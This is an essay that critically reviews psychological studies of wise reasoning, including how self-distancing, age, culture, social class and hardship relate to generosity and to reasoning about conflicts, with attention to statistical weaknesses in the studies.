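In the first study, 634 Americans answered 22 questions about how they had reasoned during a recent difficulty with a friend. They also played the game. The researchers told some to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds, and gave the rest no instructions about time. People with low scores for wise reasoning gave less when they had to wait, while people with high scores gave, if anything, slightly more. Neither change was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.051 and p = 0.18), but the difference between them was (p = 0.019).

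This result is fragile, because the researchers combined the group that decided quickly with the group that had no time instructions. When they kept all three groups separate, the overall difference just missed significance (p = 0.055). Still, wise reasoning was not linked to education, and the result held after they adjusted for how much people trusted others.

The researchers also looked at each part of wise reasoning separately. These are the correlations with giving among the 200 people who had to wait:

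| Part of wise reasoning | Correlation with giving |
|---|---|
| Seeking compromise | 0.19 |
| Taking an outsider's view | 0.19 |
| Recognizing change | 0.18 |
| Considering others' perspectives | 0.13 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 |

The last two could be due to chance, and so could the differences between all five. Recognizing change was linked to generosity about as strongly as seeking compromise was, though expecting a situation to change isn't obviously moral. This is some evidence that the link with generosity doesn't come only from values built into the test. But in the other two groups, wise reasoners were no more generous than anyone else.

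The first study also can't show that wise reasoning made people generous, because people who already want to be good may both reason more wisely and give more. Alex Huynh and colleagues found in 2017 that people who were more motivated to pursue virtue reasoned more wisely about their own conflicts, so people's values may affect how wisely they reason.

### Can a change of viewpoint make people more generous?

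To deal with this problem, Grossmann and colleagues ran two further studies in which they randomly assigned people a way of thinking. In the first, 547 people thought about the game either as "I" or in the third person, using their own names. Thinking in the third person is a form of self-distancing. In the "I" group, people who took longer gave less. In the third-person group, the time people took made no significant difference to how much they gave.

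The final study used a much weaker prompt. At the top of each page, 464 people saw either the phrase "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". Slower players again gave less in the "here and now" group but not in the "bird's-eye view" group. Afterwards, when people listed what had guided their decisions, those in the "bird's-eye view" group who had to wait used more words about morality and "us". People who used such words gave more.

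However, the researchers didn't control how long each person took. Indecision between greed and generosity could explain both a slow response and a middling contribution. Grossmann and colleagues adjusted for how extreme each contribution was, and the pattern remained in both studies. In the final study, they also told a randomly chosen group to wait at least 10 seconds. But neither the instruction nor its combination with the phrases had a significant effect on giving, so the most rigorous test of whether viewpoint changes the effect of thinking longer did not support the theory.

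Other researchers dispute the claim that deliberation makes people selfish. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, examined whether some people give money only because they don't understand the game. They found that time pressure reduced giving among those whose contributions they could confidently attribute to a wish to cooperate. They concluded that cooperation depends on deliberation rather than intuition. If so, people may not need any special kind of thinking to stop deliberation from making them selfish.

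Any gain from a change of viewpoint is also modest. Grossmann and colleagues describe their effects as small to moderate, and participants could gain or lose at most about a dollar. How someone shares a few cents with strangers online is weak evidence of how fairly they would share an inheritance.

### Humility toward opponents

Intellectual humility had the weakest link with giving, but it may matter more when people disagree. In *Intellectual Humility and Perceptions of Political Opponents* (2020), Matthew Stanley, Alyssa Sinclair and Paul Seli found that people who were less humble about their political views thought worse of their opponents' intelligence and moral character and were less willing to befriend them.

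This could mean that admitting we may be wrong makes us fairer to people who disagree, or that disliking opponents makes people more certain of their own views. The humility and the attitudes were also self-reported.

More humility isn't always an improvement, either. An American in 1850 who was certain that slavery was wrong would not have become a better person by doubting it, even if doubt had made him more civil to slaveholders. Humility should help most when people are more confident than their evidence justifies.

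### Understanding a rival

Considering other people's perspectives can also make people behave worse. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman asked people to think about how others saw a dispute over limited resources. This lowered the share people said was fair for themselves, but they then took more. The researchers argued that people who imagined the others' thoughts expected them to be selfish, and so acted selfishly first. The effect was weaker when the situation encouraged cooperation.

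Jason Pierce, Gavin Kilduff and colleagues reported similar results in *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013). In competitive situations, taking the other side's perspective made people more willing to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive a partner and cheat on a word puzzle. They seemed to be protecting themselves against what they expected a rival to do.

This matters for interpreting tests of wise reasoning, which often involve a conflict with a friend. Someone who wants to keep a friend has a reason to use his understanding of other people kindly. When he negotiates with a rival, he may use the same understanding to see what the rival fears, and the test doesn't measure whether he would exploit that fear.

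## Why do people reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than their own?

How wisely people reason also depends on whose conflict it is. A man may urge a friend to hear his wife's side of a quarrel, then refuse to hear his own wife's side. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave famously good advice but managed his own life badly. If the paradox is real, people can have the knowledge and intelligence to reason wisely and still fail to do so in their own conflicts.

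### Imagining an affair

Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon’s Paradox*, tested the idea in three experiments with 693 people. In the first, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined an affair. Half imagined that their own partner had slept with a close friend of theirs, and the other half imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. After thinking for a few minutes about how the relationship would develop, they answered four questions:

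- How important is it to have more information?
- How important is it to search for a compromise?
- How much did you consider the perspectives of the other people involved?
- How many different outcomes do you see?

The students answered the first three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. For the fourth, judges counted the outcomes each student listed, usually about three, without knowing which version the student had imagined. Grossmann and Kross then combined the answers into a single score for wise reasoning.

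Students who imagined a friend's problem scored much higher than those who imagined their own. The difference between the groups accounted for about 25% of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the friend group would outscore one from the other group about 79% of the time.

However, a higher score may not mean better judgment. People usually know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so wanting more information about it may just be sensible. Someone whose partner has slept with a friend may also have good reason not to compromise. In the third experiment, Grossmann and Kross asked people how certain they were of their answers, but dropped this question because the responses barely correlated with the rest of the score. Such a weak correlation is surprising if the score partly measures humility.

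### Thinking about oneself by name

The second experiment used the same affair scenario with 120 new students to test whether self-distancing could close the gap. A student named Anna who imagined her own partner's affair would ask herself either "Why am I feeling this way?" or "Why is Anna feeling this way?" Other students imagined the affair happening to a friend, and either put themselves in the friend's place and used "I" or used the friend's name.

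The third experiment repeated this with 469 American adults and a story about betrayal involving friends or family. People aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as people aged 20 to 40, and self-distancing helped both groups. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in scores each comparison explained.

| Comparison | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's problem and own problem in the first person | 12% | 5% |
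| Own problem in the third person and in the first person | 6% | 1.5% |
| Friend's problem and own problem in the third person | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The paper's subtitle overstates the effect by claiming that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported test statistics imply that self-distancing closed about 80% of the gap in the second experiment and 60% in the third. The remaining gap in the third experiment was close to statistical significance (p = 0.071).

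Grossmann and Kross also combined the two experiments and estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.98 to 1.28, wide enough to include a gap as large as the one in the first experiment. So there is good evidence that self-distancing reduced the gap, but not that it eliminated it.

### Losing an election as an Icelander

Two earlier experiments used people's real worries. In the first experiment of *Boosting wisdom* (Kross and Grossmann, 2012), 57 students and recent graduates without jobs talked to an interviewer about how the recession would affect their careers. Some imagined events unfolding before their own eyes, and others imagined watching them as a distant observer. The distant observers more often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge and expected circumstances to change.

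In the second study, shortly before the 2008 American presidential election, 54 students with strong political views imagined their candidate losing and predicted what would happen to two issues they cared about. Some reasoned as a citizen living in the United States, and others as a citizen of Iceland living in Iceland. Those who reasoned as Icelanders again showed more humility and expected more change, and their political views became less extreme.

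These experiments improve on the 2014 ones because the raters who scored what the students said didn't know which instructions the students had received. But an actual Icelander would know less about American politics and have less at stake, so some students may have sounded humble because they were playing the part. At the end, 8 of the 25 "Icelanders" signed up for a discussion group with members of both parties, compared with 3 of the other 29. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059), and signing up takes little effort.

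### What gets in the way?

Grossmann and Kross think that people in a conflict focus too narrowly on their own point of view, so they miss what others think and how the situation might change. Strong emotions may narrow their attention further. People may also be protecting themselves. A husband who admits that his wife has a point may have to admit that he behaved badly, but he risks nothing by telling a friend to admit the same.

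Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, studied what causes the gap. They asked 399 people online to recall a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how useful 21 wise-reasoning strategies would be for resolving the conflict. The average rating was 3.73 for a friend's conflict and 3.50 for their own.

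People thinking about their own conflicts also reported fewer positive feelings and less self-transcendence (a sense of connection to something larger). Xu and colleagues propose that a personal conflict dampens people's mood, which makes them more self-absorbed and less open to wise strategies.

Their results only modestly support this explanation. After they accounted for mood and self-transcendence, about 0.16 points of the original 0.23-point gap remained, so most of it had another cause. They also seem to have asked about mood after the questions on reasoning, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

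The results don't fit the idea that anger is the main problem, either. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any negative emotion, and people thinking about their own conflicts just felt less interested, excited and enthusiastic. But they were remembering the conflicts, and anger might matter more during a quarrel. The researchers also didn't directly measure whether people were protecting themselves.

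### Do people who care about virtue avoid the problem?

A person's motives may also affect the size of this gap. In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) asked 267 students how much they cared about virtue, such as contributing to others or pursuing a personal ideal. The students then rated how useful wise-reasoning strategies would be for either their own conflict or a friend's. Students who cared less about virtue rated the strategies as more useful when the conflict was a friend's, while those who cared more rated them about equally useful in either case.

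In a second study, 356 American adults rated the strategies for both kinds of conflict. Huynh and colleagues first reported that the gap again depended significantly on the pursuit of virtue (p = 0.032). They later published a correction because their method of standardizing scores was wrong for a study in which each person gave two sets of ratings. The corrected result was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), and neither was the overall gap between people's own conflicts and their friends' (p = 0.099).

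Caring about virtue may make people fairer in their own quarrels, or people who say they want to be good may just be more likely to call wise strategies useful. The first study is some evidence against the second explanation, because students who cared more about virtue rated the strategies as more useful only for their own conflicts. In the second study, people who cared more about virtue gave higher ratings for both their own and other people's conflicts. Huynh and colleagues also tried to change people's motives by having them affirm their values, but this made no difference to the ratings.

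### Practicing with a diary

If people reason badly about their own conflicts because they rarely step back from them, practice at stepping back might help. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments where people kept a diary about their social lives.

The first lasted four weeks and began with 149 Canadians. Each day, a computer program asked which social events they had experienced and picked one, unpleasant if possible, for them to write about. One group wrote in the third person, using their own names as much as possible, while the control group wrote in the first person. On the last day of each week, both groups could write however they liked. Because people skipped some days and had nothing suitable to report on other days, they completed about nine practice sessions on average.

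About a week before the training and again about a week after, everyone came to the laboratory, recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter, and wrote their thoughts about it. Two raters who didn't know which group people were in scored these accounts on five themes. They gave a theme 1 if it didn't appear, 2 for one brief mention, 3 for several brief mentions, 4 for one in-depth discussion, and 5 for two or more in-depth discussions.

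Maria and Daniel have quarrelled over whether their elderly father should move into a care home. Two accounts that Maria might write of the quarrel show how the scoring works.

Someone describing their own conflict in the first person might write, "I told Daniel that Dad had fallen again, and he said I was exaggerating. I do all the work and he lectures me from another country. I suppose he's worried too. But he's wrong, and I'm not calling him again until he apologizes."

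A third-person account might read, "Maria told Daniel that Dad had fallen again, and he said she was exaggerating. She was hurt, because she does all the work. But Daniel last saw Dad at Christmas, when he was walking well. He has only her word that things are worse, and he may find it easier to doubt her than to accept that Dad is getting weaker. Maria doesn't know how likely another fall is. She could ask the doctor to speak to them both."

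| Theme | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 1 | 2 |
| Recognizing that things may change | 1 | 1 |
| Considering other people's perspectives | 2 | 4 |
| Searching for a compromise | 1 | 1 |
| Looking for a way to resolve the conflict | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The second account scores higher because Maria thinks about why Daniel doubts her, admits what she doesn't know and proposes a next step. She gets no points for using her own name. If she had written "Maria is right, and Daniel should apologize", she would have scored 1 on every theme.

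### How much did people improve?

The actual improvements were much smaller than Maria's. In the four-week experiment, average scores rose by 0.13 points in the third-person group and 0.02 in the control group, after adjusting for the uneven spread of the scores. Someone who briefly mentions one theme they had previously left out raises their average by 0.2. The third-person group improved at showing humility, considering other people's perspectives and resolving the conflict, but not at recognizing change or seeking compromise.

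The two groups' increases differed statistically significantly (p = 0.007), but their scores after the training did not (p = 0.32). The third-person group also lost more people, with 57 of its 77 members attending the final session, compared with 63 of 72 in the control group. If people who found the exercise pointless were more likely to leave, the training would look more effective than it was. Grossmann and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for missing data, but this may not completely remove the problem.

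Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. It lasted only a week, but it had 406 participants, who were recruited online, and few of them dropped out. It also added a third group, who kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. These were the increases in average scores:

| How people wrote their diaries | Increase |
|---|---|
| Third person | 0.31 |
| First person | 0.16 |
| No instructions about pronouns | 0.13 |

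This time the third-person group scored higher than both other groups after the training (p = 0.045 for each comparison). But the other groups also improved, so around half of the third-person group's increase may have come from keeping a diary or retaking the test. Every participant kept a diary, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The researchers also found some evidence that the training worked by broadening people's attention. In the first experiment, people who had practiced writing in the third person used "we" and "us" more often relative to "I" and "me" when they later described a conflict. This shift statistically accounted for only about 14% of their improvement.

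### Is the effect real?

Xu and colleagues, working independently of Grossmann's group, also found that people reason more wisely about their friends' conflicts than their own. But the gap they found was much smaller than the one in the first 2014 experiment. In their data, a random person thinking about a friend's conflict would outscore a random person thinking about his own about 60% of the time, compared with 79% in the earlier experiment.

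The studies also measured different things. Grossmann and Kross mostly asked people how they had thought about a problem, while Xu et al. and Huynh et al. asked which strategies would be useful. Xu et al. suggest that a small gap in what people consider useful could become a larger gap in what they do. That is possible, but the original estimate may also have been too high.

Imagined conflicts create another difficulty, because a student who imagines an affair for a few minutes may not know how she would react to a real one. Recalled conflicts are more realistic, but people know far more about their own than about their friends'. Maria knows how often Daniel has ignored her suggestions, so she might reasonably expect a compromise to fail. A friend who has never met Daniel might recommend a compromise only because she doesn't know this.

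People may also guess what the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If someone asks Anna to view her problem from outside and then asks how much she considered other people's perspectives, she can easily guess which answer they want. The diary experiments are less vulnerable to this, because participants described a new conflict without instructions to distance themselves and raters scored what they wrote. But after weeks of practice, some may still have realized that the researchers wanted a detached account.

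### Does self-distancing change what people do?

Even if self-distancing makes people reason more wisely, their conflicts may not go any better. PsyPost's *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict* (2020) describes two studies by Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann in which people thought about conflicts in advance. Those who reasoned more wisely found more meaning in the conflicts and felt closer to the other person afterwards. But they didn't seem to have fewer conflicts or get better outcomes, and all the evidence was self-reported.

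In the public goods game, people who thought as "I" gave less when they took longer to decide, but people who thought in the third person did not. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* (Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues, 2022) also describes earlier experiments in which people imagined that someone close to them had committed a crime. Those who thought about it in the third person were less likely to lie to protect the offender. Both results suggest that distance makes people fairer.

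Gainsburg and colleagues, however, found that distance can make people more selfish. They cite the basketball player LeBron James, who left his home-state team for a stronger one and explained that he wanted to do "what's best for LeBron James". To test whether talking about oneself by name encourages self-interest, they used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to give to a stranger, who has no say.

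Across three experiments, 774 people asked themselves either "What should I do?" or the same question with their own name in place of "I". The table shows how much of $10 they kept. In the third experiment they divided $5, so its figures are doubled.

| Experiment | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (141 students) | $5.54 | $6.28 |
| 2 (398 people online) | $7.38 | $7.46 |
| 3 (235 people online) | $7.43 | $8.17 |
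| All three, adjusted for differences between experiments | $6.78 | $7.30 |

The combined difference of 52 cents is small but statistically significant (p = 0.005). In the third experiment, people also wrote about their decision, and those who used their own names wrote less about fairness and other moral considerations. This accounted for about 37% of the difference in what they kept.

The evidence is weaker than the combined result suggests. The second experiment was the largest and found almost no difference. In the third, the researchers excluded 61 people for not following the writing instructions, all from the third-person group. If half of the 296 participants were in each group, that was about 41% of the third-person group. People willing to write about themselves by name may differ from those who ignored the instruction, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

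Gainsburg and colleagues suggest that distance helps people do whatever is rational in the circumstances. They point out that giving money away in the dictator game can only cost the giver, while cooperation in a public goods game can benefit everyone. But this doesn't explain the earlier result, because a selfish player in that public goods game also did best by keeping everything.

A better explanation may be that people can take an outside view of a whole group or of one person. Someone who takes a bird's-eye view of a game may see players with equal claims. Someone who asks "What should Anna do?" may look for what is best for Anna, as a good lawyer would. A lawyer can stay calm, admit what she doesn't know and understand the other side's case while still working for her client.

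## Do age, experience and culture make people wiser?

Writing a diary in the third person for a few weeks may improve people's reasoning slightly, but most of us expect wisdom to come from decades of living. If living longer alone made people wiser, an idealized person might need only more time. Psychologists have compared people who differ in age, country, social class and experience of hardship. The results depend a good deal on which test of wisdom they used.

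### Older people in Michigan

The best-known evidence that people grow wiser with age comes from *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, by Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2010). They chose households at random from the phone book in one Michigan county and interviewed 247 adults aged up to 93. Each person read three invented newspaper articles about conflicts in unfamiliar places. In one, people from Kyrgyzstan were moving to Tajikistan and wanted to keep their customs, but the Tajiks wanted them to give those customs up. An interviewer asked what would happen next and why.

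Raters who didn't know anyone's age scored the answers from 1 to 3 on six themes, such as considering other people's perspectives and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. One person scored high for pointing out that Tajiks would see only that immigrants were changing their country, while immigrants might be upset that their children were growing up differently. Someone who said immigrants should adapt or leave scored low on recognizing uncertainty.

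Within a year, about 200 of the same people came back to discuss real letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. Older people scored higher in both sessions, but the correlation between age and wise reasoning was 0.51 for conflicts between groups and only 0.21 for personal ones. At those correlations, about 67% of the older half would be in the top half for reasoning about group conflicts, and about 57% for personal ones. When the researchers combined the two sessions, the top fifth of scorers had an average age of 65, compared with 45 for everyone else.

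The older people scored higher on wisdom even though they did worse on tests of mental speed. The link with age remained after adjusting for intelligence, education and social position. Wisdom researchers and professional counselors agreed that the high-scoring answers were wiser. Grossmann and colleagues concluded that it might be advisable to give older people key roles in legal decisions, counseling and negotiations between groups.

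That recommendation looks less well supported when we separate the six themes. The table shows how each theme correlated with age among 225 Americans aged up to 75. *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues, 2012) reports these figures and seems to use the same Michigan sample.

| Theme | Conflicts between groups | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that the conflict will be resolved | 0.39 | −0.09 |
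| Considering other people's perspectives | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Looking for a compromise | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Seeing several possible outcomes | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Expecting change | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Admitting the limits of one's knowledge | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Neither correlation for the last theme was statistically significant, so there is little evidence here that older people are more intellectually humble. In conflicts between groups, age was most strongly linked to predicting a good outcome, but that is also the least convincing sign of wisdom, since people might predict one just because they are optimists.

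### Different tests, different ages

Other tests of wisdom give different answers. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, a review of research on aging and wisdom, reports three patterns:

| Test of wisdom | Pattern across ages |
|---|---|
| Ardelt's questionnaire, the Berlin test and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Highest between about 40 and 60 |
| Grossmann's rated interviews | Rises steadily with age |
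| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Lowest in the middle of the age range |

Middle-aged people do best on three tests and worst on another. The results in the last two rows are especially hard to reconcile, because Grossmann helped to develop both tests and they cover much the same themes. But people taking the scale describe how they reasoned about their own conflicts, while people in the interviews discuss other people's. Perhaps older people reason more wisely than younger people about strangers' conflicts, but not much more wisely about their own. The betrayal experiment by Grossmann and Kross only partly supports this, since older adults reasoned no more wisely than younger ones about either their own problems or a friend's.

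The effect of age may also depend on the task. According to Rakoczy (2017), the ability to take other people's perspectives seems to stay about the same through most of adulthood when the task doesn't favor any age group. It can increase with age in tasks with fairly concrete questions about realistic conflicts, like those in the Michigan interviews.

Scores on Ardelt's questionnaire fall in later life. In *How to measure wisdom*, their correlation with age was −0.17 overall but −0.39 for the cognitive part, which measures the desire to understand life. Glück and Weststrate suggest that this desire may decline with age. If so, old people might lose some of it while remaining as compassionate as before.

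Ardelt and Jeste (2023), in *Declining Health and Sense of Mastery*, propose that illness is part of the reason older people report less wisdom. Older people who are in pain and losing control of their daily lives may care more about regaining it than about the deeper truth. Among 976 people aged 51 to 99, older people tended to report worse health, less sense of control and less wisdom. But feeling ill and helpless could also make people describe themselves more negatively.

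Wisdom scores may peak at different ages for different people. *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels* cites a study using Ardelt's questionnaire in which, among people with an intermediate level of education, men's scores were highest at 45 and women's at 61. Aging alone can't easily explain a 16-year gap between men and women with similar schooling.

These results may undermine the idea of wisdom less than they seem to. Glück says that neither experts nor the public expect everyone to become steadily wiser, because growing wiser requires people to examine themselves critically and many don't want to. Age might then matter only for a few exceptional people. But researchers also expect the wisest people to be older than average, and in *How to measure wisdom* the top quarter of scorers were not older than the rest on any of the four tests. On Ardelt's test, they were younger.

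### Aging or generation?

Even a strong correlation with age doesn't show that people change as they get older. Researchers interviewed the Michigan sample between 2007 and 2009, so the 70-year-olds were born in the late 1930s and the 30-year-olds in the late 1970s. The two groups also went to different schools, lived through different events and may have learned different manners.

Suppose that in 2008, 70-year-olds scored 60 on a wisdom test and 30-year-olds scored 50. If aging explains the difference, the younger group should score about 60 when they reach 70 in 2048. If the older generation was always wiser, perhaps because it grew up in larger families, the younger group will still score 50 in 2048. The 2008 results would be the same in either case. Statistical adjustment can't separate the two explanations, because in any one year everyone of a given age was born at about the same time.

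Differences between generations can also hide a real effect of aging. Suppose everyone gains 10 points on a wisdom test between ages 30 and 70, but each generation starts 10 points above the one born 40 years earlier because it had better schooling. In 2008, 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds would then score the same, and researchers would wrongly conclude that people don't grow wiser with age.

Following the same people for decades would help, but people who stay in a study until they are 80 tend to be healthier than those who drop out, and an event such as a war or a pandemic can change everyone at once. The Michigan researchers screened out people with signs of cognitive impairment, so their results apply only to older people who were still cognitively healthy.

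### Japan and the United States

Grossmann and colleagues gave the Michigan interviews to 186 randomly chosen people in Tokyo and found no link between age and wise reasoning. The correlations were −0.01 for conflicts between groups and −0.06 for personal conflicts. If aging itself made people wiser, we would expect the Michigan pattern to appear in other countries too. The table shows which country scored higher at three ages.

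| Age | Conflicts between groups | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| About 33 | Japan | Japan |
| About 47 | Japan | Japan |
| About 62 | United States | Japan, by a smaller margin |

Grossmann and colleagues attribute this to how people in each country deal with conflict. Japanese children learn to value harmony and prevent disagreements, so they may learn early to consider other people's views. Americans place more value on expressing personal preferences and confront each other more directly. They therefore have more conflicts, and more varied ones, and may keep learning from them throughout their lives.

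This explanation doesn't account for older Americans doing better on conflicts between groups. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese people, whose society is more homogeneous, may expect a higher authority to settle such conflicts. They also suggest that the line between insiders and outsiders is more rigid in Japan, so people may see conflicts between groups as harder to solve and learn less about them. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. They could have checked, for example, whether the Americans who had been in the most conflicts reasoned best.

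The difference could also be generational, since older people in Tokyo grew up in a very different Japan from younger ones. Another problem is that the questions ask people to predict what will happen. If quarrels between Japanese siblings do end in compromise more often, a Japanese person who predicts one may just be describing what usually happens.

### Do people with less money reason more wisely?

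Rich and poor people may also learn different things from dealing with others. Brienza and Grossmann argue that people with little money depend more on those around them and face more uncertainty, so they have more reason to pay attention to others than better-off people, who can focus on themselves.

To test this, they asked 2,145 Americans online to recall a recent difficulty with a friend or at work and describe how they had reasoned about it. They then made three comparisons:

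- *Between states.* People in richer states reported less wise reasoning. The correlation between a state's social class and its average score was −0.39. They measured class by the jobs people did, how many lacked health insurance and how much they worried about money.
- *Between individuals.* People with more income and education also reported less wise reasoning than others in their own state.
- *Between situations.* Among 730 people who answered extra questions, those who had higher status than the other person in the conflict reported less wise reasoning.

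The first figure is a correlation between state averages, which can be much larger than the correlation between people because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Wise reasoning varied much more within states than between them.

The third comparison suggests that power may explain part of the pattern. A waitress who quarrels with her manager has to work out what he is thinking and find a compromise, because she could lose her job. The manager can ignore her point of view with little risk to himself. She would score higher, but she might behave just as he does if she were promoted.

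Brienza and Grossmann also re-analyzed interviews with 199 people from Michigan, which avoids relying on people's descriptions of their own reasoning. After adjusting for intelligence, gender and the length of the answers, people who had never attended college scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher than the rest for their reasoning about personal conflicts (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.82). There was no such difference for conflicts between groups.

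This support is weaker than it seems because the result depends on the roughly two dozen people in the Michigan sample, about one in nine, who had not attended college. Wise reasoning also didn't fall steadily with education, since people with some college, a degree or a postgraduate degree didn't differ significantly.

More seriously, the simple correlation goes the other way. In the 2012 paper, more educated Americans reasoned slightly more wisely about personal conflicts, with a correlation of 0.16. The sign probably changed because Brienza and Grossmann adjusted for intelligence. People with larger vocabularies and more general knowledge tend both to go to college and to score higher for wise reasoning. Among equally knowledgeable people, those who skipped college may reason more wisely, but that doesn't mean people without a college education generally reason more wisely than graduates.

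The online survey is therefore the main evidence that people with fewer resources reason more wisely overall, and it relies on self-reports. Jung (2023) describes two field studies that tried to replicate a related finding, that people of high social status behave more selfishly, and found no evidence for it. This doesn't refute Brienza and Grossmann, since someone could behave selfishly and still reason wisely about a quarrel with a friend, but it is a reason to want a replication of their work too.

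### Does hardship make people wiser?

Many people believe suffering teaches wisdom, and those who have suffered often say so. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study based on interviews with 50 people aged 56 to 91 who had been through events such as bereavement, divorce or job loss. The interviewers asked how they had coped and whether the event had changed their outlook or actions.

In 2017, Nic Weststrate and Judith Glück studied more closely how people think about such events. They measured wisdom with questionnaires, a performance test and nominations by other people. Wiser people didn't reflect on their lives more often than others, but they were more likely to explore what a difficult experience meant and how it had changed them. People who focused on an event's positive side, or on how it had ended well, tended to be happier but not wiser.

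Suppose two men look back on their divorces. One says his was for the best because he later met his second wife. The other asks why he stopped listening to his first wife, and realizes he has stopped listening to his children too. The first man has found a comforting ending, while the second may feel worse but has learned something he can use.

This doesn't show that exploring a hardship makes people wise, because wise people may be more inclined to explore their hardships. Memory is also unreliable, so a woman who believes her illness made her wiser may be underestimating how wise she was before it.

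Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021), in *None the wiser*, did not rely on such distant memories. They seem to have used the same 499 people as the year-long study by Smith and colleagues, who described the worst recent event in their lives every three months. The researchers sorted the events into seven types, including social conflicts, economic hardship and major trauma. They found little sign that people reasoned more wisely as the year went on, and some sign that people reasoned less wisely when the events concerned health.

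People who viewed social conflicts from a distance stayed about as wise as they had been, while those who relived them from their own point of view became less wise. So self-distancing may protect people's reasoning during a bad year without improving it.

This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' finding that people reasoned more wisely three months after unusual distress. A person's reasoning could improve after a bad month and slip back after a calm one, leaving the year's average unchanged.

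The study could still have missed a benefit of hardship. In PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022), one of the researchers said that they had not measured people's wisdom beforehand and that growth might take longer than a year. If a man became wiser in the weeks after losing his job and only then joined the study, his scores would not change. People also wrote about a new event each time, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone spends years coming to terms with one loss. Still, it is evidence against the idea that hardship usually makes people wiser soon afterwards, and research on other kinds of personal growth after adversity has also found limited evidence of it.

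### Do people everywhere mean the same thing by wisdom?

Comparing wisdom across countries makes sense only if people in them have roughly the same idea of it. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 16 groups of people. Participants rated themselves and other people, some wise and some not, on 19 characteristics, then judged how wise each person was.

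In all the regions studied, two broad qualities lay behind the ratings. Reflective orientation roughly means thinking things through, and socio-emotional awareness means being alert to other people and their feelings. Participants thought the wisest people had both. But according to the British Psychological Society's summary, socio-emotional awareness made someone seem wiser only if they also seemed reflective. People who seemed emotionally aware but not reflective came across as less wise.

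Psychologists disagree about whether to include empathy in their definition of wisdom. Ordinary people in many countries seem to agree with Glück that sensitivity to others is part of wisdom, but they don't think it is enough. They also rated themselves as less reflective than most of the wise people they considered, but more socially and emotionally aware. It is unlikely that most of them were right about being more aware, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask people how compassionate they are.

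The agreement has limits. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient, so the groups may not represent their countries. Participants also chose from a list of 19 characteristics, and might have named others if asked an open question. People in different places may agree that wise people are reflective but disagree about what a reflective person would do. After an insult, one community might admire a man for calmly explaining why he was hurt, while another might admire him for saying nothing.

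People also disagree about whether anyone can become wiser. *Wisdom Once Gained Is Not Easily Lost* cites research in which North Americans often saw wisdom as a fixed trait, while people in more collectivist cultures saw it as changeable. Someone who thinks wisdom is fixed may see little point in trying to learn it.

### Does the same test work everywhere?

A test might not measure wisdom equally well everywhere, even if people everywhere agreed on what wisdom is. Suppose Aiko in Tokyo and Anna in Michigan are equally wise, but Aiko has learned that open disagreement is rude, so she scores 4 out of 5 for seeking compromise and Anna scores 3. If this happens to many people, the test will make Japan look wiser only because of a difference in manners.

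Researchers can check for this by comparing people from the two countries who have the same overall level of wisdom, as estimated from all the questions together. If the Japanese still score a point higher on compromise, that question means something different in the two countries and shouldn't be used to compare them. A test has measurement invariance when its questions work the same way in each group. *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* reports that a short Spanish version of Ardelt's questionnaire passed such a check across ages, sexes and levels of education. That makes it safer to compare older and younger people who take the Spanish version, but not to compare Spain with Japan.

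For the interviews in Tokyo and Michigan, Grossmann and colleagues had a rater from each country score 50 translated answers from the other country, and the raters agreed 80% of the time. This shows that Japanese and American raters can apply the scoring rules in much the same way, but not that high scores reflect the same quality in both countries.

Grossmann and colleagues found that in personal conflicts, Americans of all ages talked more about resolving the conflict, although the Japanese had higher scores overall. They suggest that an explicit focus on resolving conflicts may not be part of wise reasoning everywhere. If they had left that theme out of the scores, the Japanese would have been further ahead. The gap might have been smaller if they had instead left out compromise, on the grounds that Japanese manners encourage it.

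## Would more knowledge and faster thought be enough to idealize a person's values?

Neither age nor hardship reliably makes people wiser, so an idealized person would probably need more than extra years of life. Philosophers who idealize people usually give them more facts, a more vivid imagination and better logic. They do this because people often want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know they are incompatible. People also fail to want things they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

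A theory that defines a person's good by their desires has to specify which improvements would make those desires a better guide, because it can't rely only on the desires the person happens to have.

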